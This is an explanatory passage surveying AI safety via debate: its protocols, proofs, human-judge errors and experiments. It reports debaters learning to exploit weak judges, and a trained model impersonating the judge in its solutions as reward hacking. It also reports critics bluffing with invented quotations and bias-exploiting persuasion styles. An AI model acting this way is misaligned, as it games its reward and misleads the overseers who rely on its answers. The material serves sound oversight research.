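Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle is likely to be flawed in practice, and they leave open whether debate can still work if the oracle answers a limited set of questions wrongly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a separate requirement from solving the problem of obfuscated arguments.

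## Protocols that limit fragile arguments

An obfuscated argument works because its conclusion depends on every step. One false step in a thousand overturns the conclusion, and neither debater can find that step. If the conclusion could survive a few false steps, a debater defending a false conclusion would have to get many steps wrong, and a few random checks would probably find one. Two recent protocols therefore let Alice win only with arguments that tolerate some error. Unlike doubly-efficient debate, they don't require her to write out the whole argument.

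### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed the first of these protocols in 2025. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to say where he is wrong. Bob doesn't have to find a flaw himself. Their main theorem contained an error, which Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which lists all six as authors, gives the corrected proof.

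The paper compares Bob to someone reviewing code. A reviewer can often tell which parts are likely to contain a bug without being able to point to one, and can ask for tests. Alice then has to supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if Bob has doubts about each test.

Alice begins by answering yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with Bob's probability then produces a "yes" or "no", and Alice gets a small opening reward if it matches her answer. Each round after that goes as follows:

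1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She divides the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. A trusted random draw selects one combination, and a fixed rule works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
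5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round a human answers the remaining sub-claim, and that answer takes the place of the random draw. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. With the rounds numbered from d down to 0, Alice's reward in round k is

rᵏ × s × (result − p)

where p is Bob's earlier probability, the result is 1 for true and 0 for false, and s is +1 if Alice called p too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 otherwise. The factor r is 1/ρ, where ρ is a number that the designer fixes in advance, so each round has stakes ρ times as high as the one before. The opening reward is the smallest, at rᵈ⁺¹.

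Human judgment enters the rewards only in the last round. The earlier rounds test whether Bob's estimates agree with one another.

In an invented example, Alice correctly claims that more than half of 12 studies found that a drug works. Eight of them did, and a human can check any one study. There is one level of sub-claims, and ρ is 4. The table gives Alice's expected reward for three ways Bob might behave.

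| Source of Alice's reward | Bob is honest throughout | Bob says 50%, then is honest | Bob says 50% and stays consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening draw | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Check on Bob's consistency | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Human answer | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Total | 1/16 | 5/32 | 5/32 |

By saying 50%, Bob halves Alice's opening reward but loses more than he saved. If he then gives honest estimates for the studies, they contradict his 50%. To stay consistent, he has to give estimates that imply the majority fails half the time. He can do this least noticeably by supposing that, half the time, a random two of the eight favourable studies are wrong. Each favourable study then gets a probability of 7/8. Alice picks one, says the estimate is too low, and gains 1/8 when the human confirms the study.

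### Why fragile arguments lose

Bob loses a lot by lying here because a majority with some margin is hard to overturn with small changes to the statements' probabilities. Suppose Alice's claim instead depended on 100 statements all being true, with the same ρ. Bob could keep to his 50% by lowering each statement's probability by only half a percentage point. Alice would then get 1/32 + 1/200, or about 0.036, even though she told the truth throughout. She would get 1/16 from an honest Bob, so Bob would gain by lying.

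The protocol therefore needs a limit on how much small errors in the sub-claims can change the conclusion. Start from the correct answers and introduce random errors in any pattern, as long as no single answer is wrong with probability above ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

The drug argument is 4-stable, while the conjunction of 100 statements is only 100-stable. The 2025 version made a mistake in its definition of stability, which limited changes in each sub-claim's probability given the answers to the others. The corrected definition uses each sub-claim's probability taken on its own.

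If Alice can answer every sub-claim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however much computing power Bob has. The protection against a dishonest Alice holds on average. For any policy she adopts, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most

P(Alice answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more.

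This second result doesn't require stability, and it covers obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the claim is false and that each sub-claim is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks a sub-claim and calls his estimate too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so Bob does well by reporting his uncertainty.

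Together, the two results describe a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is over 95% when ε is 1%. But the conditions are demanding. If ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, the theorem requires that all but about one question in 25,600 have an argument that Alice can fully answer, and it requires the same for stability. The guarantee is also an average over the questions used in training, so a designer can't tell which of Alice's answers are wrong.

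The theorem's bound on Bob's computation is also large. It contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims, because he needs a probability for every combination of answers. The factor is 512 for three sub-claims, about 69 billion for 12, and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The proof builds Bob's policy by a procedure that nobody could run, since each step needs the true answers. It therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him. The paper recommends updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice, so that she usually faces a policy near his best response.

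The stability requirement puts an honest Alice at a disadvantage when her only argument is fragile. A mathematical proof fails if any step fails, and this protocol rejects such arguments whether they are true or false. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests having software check the mathematical sub-claims and keeping debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Measuring how easily errors overturn a conclusion

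Stability is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many inputs an algorithm has to read. Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen use it to build a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

Suppose Alice has marked each sub-claim true or false. Call a set of sub-claims sensitive if reversing her answers to everything in the set, and to nothing else, reverses the conclusion. Now give each sensitive set B a weight w_B of at least zero. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible when the sets that contain any given sub-claim have a combined weight of at most 1:

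maximise the sum of w_B over all sensitive sets B

subject to: for each sub-claim i, the sum of w_B over sensitive sets containing i is at most 1

This is a linear program, and it has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual gives a weight tᵢ of at least zero to each sub-claim and looks for the smallest total that still puts enough weight on every sensitive set:

minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

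subject to: for each sensitive set B, the sum of tᵢ over the sub-claims in B is at least 1

Eight of the 12 studies are marked favourable. A sensitive set must include at least two of those eight, because it takes two reversals to bring the favourable count down to six, which is no longer more than half. The eight studies form 28 pairs, and each study belongs to seven of them. If each pair has a weight of 1/7, the weights of the pairs containing any one study add up to exactly 1, which is the limit. The total weight is then 28/7 = 4. In the dual, giving each of the eight studies a weight of 1/2 puts at least 1 on every sensitive set, also for a total of 4. No valid set weights can total more than valid weights in the dual, so the value is 4.

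The same calculation works for any large number n of studies with two thirds marked favourable. Overturning the majority takes about n/6 reversals, so each of the 2n/3 favourable studies needs a weight of about 6/n, and the total is about 4. With 99 studies and 66 marked favourable, it takes 17 reversals, and the total is exactly 66/17, or about 3.9.

A conjunction of n true claims is much more sensitive. Reversing any one of them makes the conclusion false, so each claim is a sensitive set by itself. Giving each set a weight of 1 makes the total n. The dual must put a weight of at least 1 on each claim, so it also gives n. A narrow majority is also very sensitive. If Alice concludes that most of 99 studies are favourable because exactly 50 are, reversing any of the 50 overturns her conclusion, so the sensitivity is 50.

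### Catching a false answer by sampling

The new protocol fixes a limit ρ and a depth d, which is the number of times Alice will divide a claim. One run goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She divides the current claim into sub-claims and marks each one true or false. If her markings don't imply her answer to the current claim, she loses.
3. Bob solves the dual program. If the sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses.
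4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight tᵢ, and it becomes the current claim.
5. After d divisions, a human answers the current claim. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Suppose Alice's first answer is false. If her markings were all correct, they would imply the correct answer, so at least one must be wrong. Let B be the set of sub-claims she marked wrongly. Reversing her markings on B makes every marking correct and reverses the conclusion, so B is a sensitive set. The dual therefore puts a total weight of at least 1 on B. Because Alice passed the check in step 3, the weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.

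If he does pick one, Alice is defending a false answer again, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, the human receives a claim that Alice has marked wrongly with probability at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ = ρ⁻ᵈ

unless she has already lost by failing a check. This holds for each individual question and for any policy of Alice's.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a false answer loses at least one run in 64 on average. A designer who repeats the debate and rejects Alice's answer if she loses any run needs 293 runs for a 99% chance of rejecting a false answer, since (63/64)²⁹³ is just under 1%. Each run takes one human answer, while checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 human answers if every claim has 99 sub-claims.

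Bob needs to know only the structure of Alice's argument, not which of her sub-claims are false, so hiding the flaw from him doesn't help her. An obfuscated argument with ten rounds of splitting in two still passes the sensitivity check if ρ is 2, because each split is a conjunction of two claims. But Bob's guaranteed chance of finding the flaw is then only 1/1,024, no better than picking one of the final claims at random. His guarantee beats random picking only when an argument has many sub-claims and low sensitivity.

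An honest Alice wins every run if she can find such an argument and answer all the sub-claims in it. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, she gives 297 answers per run. Her wins are guaranteed only if the human always gives the same correct answer. If people made random mistakes on 1% of questions, she would win all 293 runs only about 5% of the time. The designer would then have to compare her loss rate, about 1%, with the rate of at least 2.5% expected from a false answer, which would take more runs.

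### How many human answers any protocol needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves a lower bound for a checker that sees Alice's whole tree of sub-claims, has an honest Bob to help, can talk to Alice as much as it likes, and asks a human m questions. If the sensitivity at every division is at least ρ, there are two possible sets of human answers that imply opposite conclusions, yet the checker's chance of accepting Alice's claim differs between them by at most m/ρᵈ.

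The proof multiplies the sensitivities along the tree to show that the whole argument has a sensitivity of at least ρᵈ. So however the checker spreads its questions, there is a set of final claims that receives at most 1/ρᵈ of them on average, and reversing the human answers in that set changes the conclusion. The checker cannot detect the reversal unless it asks about one of those claims.

A checker that must be right with probability 1 − δ in both cases therefore needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ questions. For 99% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 3, the minimum is 63 questions, and the protocol uses 293. For a fixed error rate, the protocol's number of questions is within a constant factor of the best possible.

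The bound depends on treating human judgment as a black box, in which one answer reveals nothing about another. In practice, one answer can settle several questions. For example, a person who learns that a laboratory invented the data in one study will doubt its other studies. The theorem also assumes that all the final questions are different, since a tree whose final questions were all the same would need only one answer. The paper's introduction states the result for the best way of dividing a claim, but the theorem applies only to a particular tree, so another way of dividing the same claim might take less work to check.

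### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

The paper claims that following the protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for both debaters. For Alice, this is true only if she can find a low-sensitivity argument for the truth and answer its sub-claims. She then wins every run by being honest, whatever strategy Bob uses, so no other strategy can do better.

If the truth has only a fragile argument, honesty can be Alice's worst strategy. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 studies are favourable. If Alice reports this honestly, she loses because the sensitivity is 50. If she marks 66 as favourable, she passes the check, and Bob picks one of her 16 false markings with probability 16/66, or 24%. She therefore wins 76% of single runs. If she had to win 20 runs in a row, she would succeed only 0.4% of the time, but that is still more often than if she were honest. The sensitivity limit gives her a small incentive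 to exaggerate a narrow majority.

In a single run, sampling as prescribed is not a dominant strategy for Bob. Suppose Alice marks eight of 12 studies as favourable, two of them wrongly. Bob catches her a quarter of the time by sampling one of the eight, but if he knew which two markings were false, he could choose one and always win. Over 20 runs, sampling catches her at least once 99.7% of the time, so knowing the flaw would improve his chances by at most 0.3 percentage points. Sampling is therefore close to dominant against false answers if the designer repeats the debate often enough.

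Repetition doesn't help when Alice gives the right answer with a mistake in her argument. Say nine of the 12 studies are favourable and she marks only eight as favourable. The four she marks as unfavourable have zero weight in the dual program, because finding one of them favourable would only strengthen her case. If Bob samples as prescribed, he never picks her mistake, but if he knew about it, he could win every run. This is harmless if the designer cares only about the main answer, since Alice's is right, but it means sampling isn't even approximately dominant for Bob.

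The theorem proves that one fixed policy gives Bob a known chance of beating any false answer, whatever Alice does. Prover-estimator debate does not provide this guarantee.

A designer could also take the choice away from Bob. His instructions are to solve a linear program and then pick at random, and a computer program could do both for simple rules such as majority voting. In a causal graph, his decision node would then become a chance node with fixed probabilities, and his incentives wouldn't matter. The proof of the lower bound already treats Bob and the judge as a single checker.

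### Removing the opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi begin with only one debater in *How to Avoid Debate*, from July 2026. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that a single prover can't efficiently convince a verifier about every task that uses a black-box oracle. When the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore restrict the tasks to ε-robust ones, whose results stay the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

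Their most economical method for robust tasks uses cryptography:

1. Alice carries out the task and lists every question for the human, with its answer.
2. She sends the verifier a hash, a short fingerprint that stops her from changing the list later.
3. She proves cryptographically that the task's instructions, followed with the answers on her list, produce the result she claims.
4. The verifier picks entries at random, Alice reveals them, and a human answers those questions.

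With ε at 1%, the verifier checks 200 entries. If more than 1% of the list is wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss the errors is at most about 13%, and 459 checks would bring it down to 1%. If 1% or less is wrong, robustness ensures that the result is still right. The protocol needs the same number of human answers whether the list has a thousand questions or a billion.

The method protects only against a prover with limited computing power, since an unlimited one could find two lists with the same fingerprint. Another version in the paper works against unlimited provers, but it needs more communication, and more human answers when later questions depend on earlier ones.

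Robustness resembles low sensitivity, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that an ε-robust task has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. Still, neither the single-prover method nor the debate replaces the other. The single prover needs complete instructions for the task at the start and must carry out all of them. In the debate, Alice can decide how to divide a claim as she goes, and she works through only the part that Bob samples.

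The paper's second special case needs only one question. The oracle must follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula so constrained that two different ones agree at very few points. Checking a single random point therefore exposes almost any false list. A database can be extended into such a formula, but the verifier must be able to query points that don't correspond to any real entry, and a person can't answer those queries. Chen, Kalai and Xi present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

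In a causal graph of the method, which the paper doesn't draw, Bob's decision and reward disappear. A random draw replaces his influence on X, the question that reaches a person. Alice also loses much of her influence on X, because the task's instructions determine what belongs on the list. She regains some if she proposes the research plan or contract that the task checks, since different proposals raise different questions.

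Without Bob, nobody has an incentive to warn the verifier about anything the instructions don't cover. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave experiments to future work, including a study of which real tasks are robust. They suggest making tasks robust by rewording a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer, which helps with independent errors but not with shared ones.

### Questions that the judge gets wrong

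All of these protocols compare a debater's claims with what a human says, so a debater can safely defend a false claim if the human is reliably wrong about some simple questions. This human may be right about nearly everything else, unlike the judge with a wrong starting belief. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice's best strategy was to record people's mistaken answers. Here she also chooses how to divide her claim, so she can steer the debate towards questions that people get wrong. If all her wrong markings concern such questions, sampling will find them as often as before, but the human will say each time that she is right.

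Alice needn't intend this or know that people are mistaken. Training rewards whatever wins, and false arguments that rely on people's mistakes win more often than those that don't. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same effect in AI systems that do safety research, where optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

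Low sensitivity gives some protection. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a false answer leads to a false final claim at least 1/64 of the time, or about 1.6%. If people are wrong about 1% of the final claims that Bob reaches, they will still catch Alice in at least about 0.6% of runs. If they are wrong about 1.6% or more, they are no longer guaranteed to catch her. These error rates are for the questions that come up in debates, and Alice can raise them by changing how she argues.

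*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to handle human errors when nobody knows where they are. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, measured against some distribution of questions. It then gives Bob a new power called rejection. Bob chooses a rule that flags at most a fraction ε of the distribution, and whenever the debate puts a flagged question to a human, he can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.

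If the assumption is true, Bob can flag every question that people get wrong and supply the correct answers. He can also replace correct answers with false ones, so Alice needs an argument that survives the loss of any such set of answers. If both debaters have unlimited ability, she can win exactly when such an argument exists.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, which lets Bob replace 100 answers. Alice claims that most of 1,000 studies are favourable, and people can judge one study at a time. Only 450 are favourable, but people wrongly approve of another 100, which would give her a majority with 550 approvals. Bob replaces those 100 answers and she loses. But she would also lose if 550 studies really were favourable and people judged every study correctly, because Bob could still replace 100 answers. To be sure of winning, she needs at least 601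 approvals.

The choice of question distribution causes more trouble. The distribution could cover the questions people ordinarily answer or the questions trained debaters ask them. Irving warns that debaters may concentrate on strange questions that make up a tiny part of the ordinary range. If they do, a low error rate on ordinary questions is weak evidence about the answers that decide debates. Designers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly, even though training favours questions that people get wrong.

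Measuring ε against ordinary questions can also give Bob too much power. In the holiday debate, questions about passports might make up less than 1% of what people are normally asked. Bob could then replace every answer about passports, and Alice could never show that the traveller's passport would arrive late. A commenter on the post made a similar objection, using an oracle that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny share of all the oracle's answers, so Bob could replace all of them with false ones.

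In practice, Bob also couldn't write down a rule that covers every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Cliff then says whether to reject each question, and resetting him each time keeps his answers consistent. The designer samples questions from the distribution to make sure that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out which human answers to distrust before he knows how the argument will develop. Building the rule up gradually is hard because the same questions may come up in different branches of an argument. Irving is also unsure how much of the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

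Someone still has to choose ε. Another commenter asks how an experiment could measure it without correct answers to compare with people's. One suggestion in reply is to give some questions to larger or more expert teams with more time and see how often their answers differ, which works only if the designer knows the distribution. The other is to raise ε until debate stops making progress on the task, then lower it a little. This bases ε on how much interference debate can tolerate while remaining useful, which may be less than the share of questions people get wrong.

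## How real judges and trained debaters compare with the models

In the two-stage game, the debaters' choice of answer depended on how often a misleading argument beats a plain restatement of the truth (60%) and how often a rebuttal beats a misleading argument (r). Both numbers were invented. The causal graph doesn't determine them, but experiments can estimate something close to them.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose directly measuring how much a supervision method favours truth-telling over deception. Most experiments report the judge's accuracy instead. If the experimenter assigns one debater the right answer and the other the wrong one, accuracy is the right answer's chance of winning. Debaters who choose their own answers have a reason to choose the right one only if that chance is above 50%.

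### Debate with one debater removed

The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI system, the consultant, argues for an answer without an opponent. Its diagram is the debate diagram without the second debater's statement A² and reward R². The path A¹ → J → R¹ remains, so the consultant has the same kind of incentive as a debater to influence the verdict, but nobody gains by exposing its errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

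Some experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Others use open consultancy, where the consultant defends the answer it reached itself. Suppose the consultant's own answers to yes-or-no questions are right 80% of the time, and the judge believes it 90% of the time, whether or not it is defending the right answer. The judge is then right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of open consultancies, but in only 50% of assigned ones. Assigned consultancy is therefore an easier baseline for debate to beat. Julian Michael says in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the AI judge in one earlier study did believe the consultant about 90% of the time.

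### Judges who can't see the evidence

In the early experiments, the debaters could see something that the judge couldn't, such as most of the pixels of a handwritten digit in the image test by Irving and colleagues. In later experiments, the judge answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. In a causal graph, the passage would have information links to both debaters and would affect the judgment only through what they said.

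Michael and colleagues (2023) had people judge debates, and Khan and colleagues (2024) used both people and language models as judges. Both found that judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy. In Michael's experiment, debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4, and many errors in the human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan's team also found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that training had a similar effect, raising the judge's accuracy by four percentage points in debate, with no such gain in consultancy.

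These results somewhat overstate the benefit of debate, since an opponent can help the judge just by quoting what the other side left out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage as well. Part of the gain therefore came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better.

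A judge who depends on the debaters for the facts may also be easy to sway. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story they hadn't read. One system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side argued in one of four styles, each meant to exploit a bias such as a preference for long speeches or trust in jargon. These styles raised that side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2), but none had a statistically significant effect on its own.

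Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the other side did, for an average of 52%. A manipulative opponent would lower that by 8.6 points to about 43%, so a debater would win more often by arguing for the wrong answer. This rough estimate assumes that the honest side doesn't use the same tricks, and the study never tested debates in which both sides did.

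The experiment also gives no estimate of r. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches and kept the opponent's original ones, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation. A reply pointing out the manipulation might have helped, since the 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But people who already disbelieved that side may have been more likely to notice the manipulation.

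The apparent effect of speaking order, a gap between 63% and 41%, could partly reflect which stories were easier. The same side always spoke first in a given story, and the culprit's accuser went first in two of the four stories.

### Judges who can see the evidence but lack skill

Debate is usually meant to help judges who lack skill, such as a person who has every line of a proof or program but can't tell whether it is right. Kenton and other researchers tested this in 2024 by having weaker language models judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than when a passage was hidden from the judge, and judges didn't consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

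Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the varying results. In their experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Debate improved this score by 7 to 16 percentage points over open consultancy in three of five pairings of models and had no measurable effect in the other two. In those three pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often without rejecting many more correct ones.

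The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. But the critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win, so the game wasn't zero-sum. The experiment therefore measures the value of a second opinion better than the effect of giving an opponent a reason to attack.

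#### Human judges with prior beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

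This is good evidence that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads to reliable verdicts. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 debate judges, and with that many judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% could be the result of guessing. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started ten points below the consultancy group. If 57.6% is about right, judges choose the correct answer more often than not, but still choose the wrong one in about two debates out of five.

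Using several judges improved accuracy. Their combined verdicts, weighted by confidence, were right 45.8% of the time before the debates and 65.3% after. Having the judges discuss the debate afterwards made no difference. Another option was to discard verdicts from unsure judges. In a pooled sample, judges who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total.

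Language models gave mixed results as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a true or false general belief about the topic. In panels of three, debate raised accuracy from 91.2% to 97.1% for judges with true beliefs and lowered it from 10.9% to 3.9% for those with false beliefs.

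These judges moved apart, which suggests that their beliefs affected how they weighed the arguments as well as where they started. A wrong starting belief alone wouldn't cause this in judges who update by Bayes' rule. If two such judges differ only in their starting odds, the same arguments multiply both judges' odds by the same factor, so both should move in the same direction. More debate wouldn't help an honest debater persuade a judge whose beliefs distort how they weigh the arguments.

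Debate seems to help even people with mistaken beliefs judge claims more accurately. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19 and reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics. AI judges imitating people with these beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. This gap suggests that a model standing in for human judges may reward different arguments than people would.

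The truth may also have an advantage in these experiments that further training could remove. Carro and colleagues note that developers train current models to be truthful, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for claims they believe. Debaters trained only to win would have a reason to become just as good at defending claims they don't believe.

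#### How persuasive AI systems can be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. In one experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for charity. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length.

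The experiments tested persuasion in conversation, which resembles consultancy. They didn't test debate before a judge, so they don't show whether an equally persuasive opponent would cancel the advantage. People may also defer to an AI system without much persuasion. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that evaluators are more likely to defer inappropriately to a system if they believe it knows more than they do.

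### What debaters learn from training

The experiments so far mostly used models that nobody had trained to win debates. Training can teach them to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Without an opponent, a model can quickly learn to persuade a judge without becoming more correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics problems, using a language model judge's verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to a coding problem and keeping the one that did best with the judge. In their test of only ten problems, choosing from more solutions made the winning ones less accurate, but adding a critic removed this effect.

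#### A critic that protects the judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of debate as a training method. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as a fixed judge. The trained model wrote a solution as Alice and criticised it as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes that it was right, and Bob's was the share that it was wrong. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

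When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned tricks such as impersonating the judge in comments, which she did in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training. When Bob criticised her solutions, the judge's verdicts remained accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Training signal | Alice's peak accuracy |
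|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but keeping accuracy at its peak may matter more, because a developer who needs debate doesn't have the correct answers and can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

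The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticism. In preliminary runs without a limit, he wrote more and more and won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped him from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that without some restriction like this, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge.

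The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to very short replies. Bob then often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations. Letting Alice reply improved both the judge's verdicts and her own accuracy, although she too used capital letters and accusations. Rebuttal helped during training with a weak judge, but it had made no measurable difference for Elasky and colleagues' untrained debaters.

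One finding supports the assumption that debaters maximise the reward in the graph. Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but his reward favoured attacking them, and he learned to attack. When the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction as well. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than an aim the system has already learned.

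Less encouragingly, when the researchers rewarded a version of Bob for convincing the judge of whichever verdict was correct, he improved only slowly. He could learn to recognise correct solutions, so the difficulty was apparently in persuading the judge. This gives some reason to doubt the premise that a refutation, once found, will convince the judge.

#### Accurate answers from inaccurate verdicts

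In a similar experiment, described in a research update on debate training, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that a critic learned to denounce every solution in strong language, whether or not it was correct. In the longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions. But the proposer's accuracy kept rising, and with the weak judge it ended higher than under consultancy. The published comparison comes from a single run of each method.

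An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose 70% of the proposer's solutions are correct.

| | Judge accepts a right solution | Judge accepts a wrong solution | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild criticism | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Harsh criticism | 20% | 5% | 42.5% |

Harsh criticism makes the judge less accurate than a coin toss, but a proposer still wins more often with a correct solution than with a wrong one. The proposer's incentive to be correct comes from the difference between how often the judge accepts correct solutions and how often the judge accepts wrong ones. The judge's overall accuracy can be a poor measure of that difference.

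### Learning to play an equilibrium

Even if a debate has a Nash equilibrium, training may not find it. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem using regret. A debater's external regret is how much more reward it would have earned over all its past debates if it had always taken the single action that was best in hindsight.

Low regret has a useful consequence in a zero-sum game. Suppose each debater's average regret is at most ε, and debater 1 wins with average probability v. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the policies that pick one of a debater's past rounds at random and play as it did then. By the definition of regret,

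u₁(π₁, σ₂) ≤ v + ε for every π₁

u₁(σ₁, π₂) ≥ v − ε for every π₂

Neither debater can therefore gain more than 2ε by switching from σ₁ or σ₂ to another policy, so the two policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. In games that aren't zero-sum, low external regret guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be correlated.

The obstacle is the number of things a debater can say. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows N = 10⁴⁰⁰ statements of 100 words. Even if the debater can consult an oracle that always finds the best response to past play, no efficient method can in general avoid regret on the order of √N, or 10²⁰⁰. But if the oracle can find the best response when the payoffs have random noise added, total regret over T debates is on the order of √(T ln N). Since ln N is only about 921, about nine million debates would bring average regret down to 0.01,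 ignoring constants.

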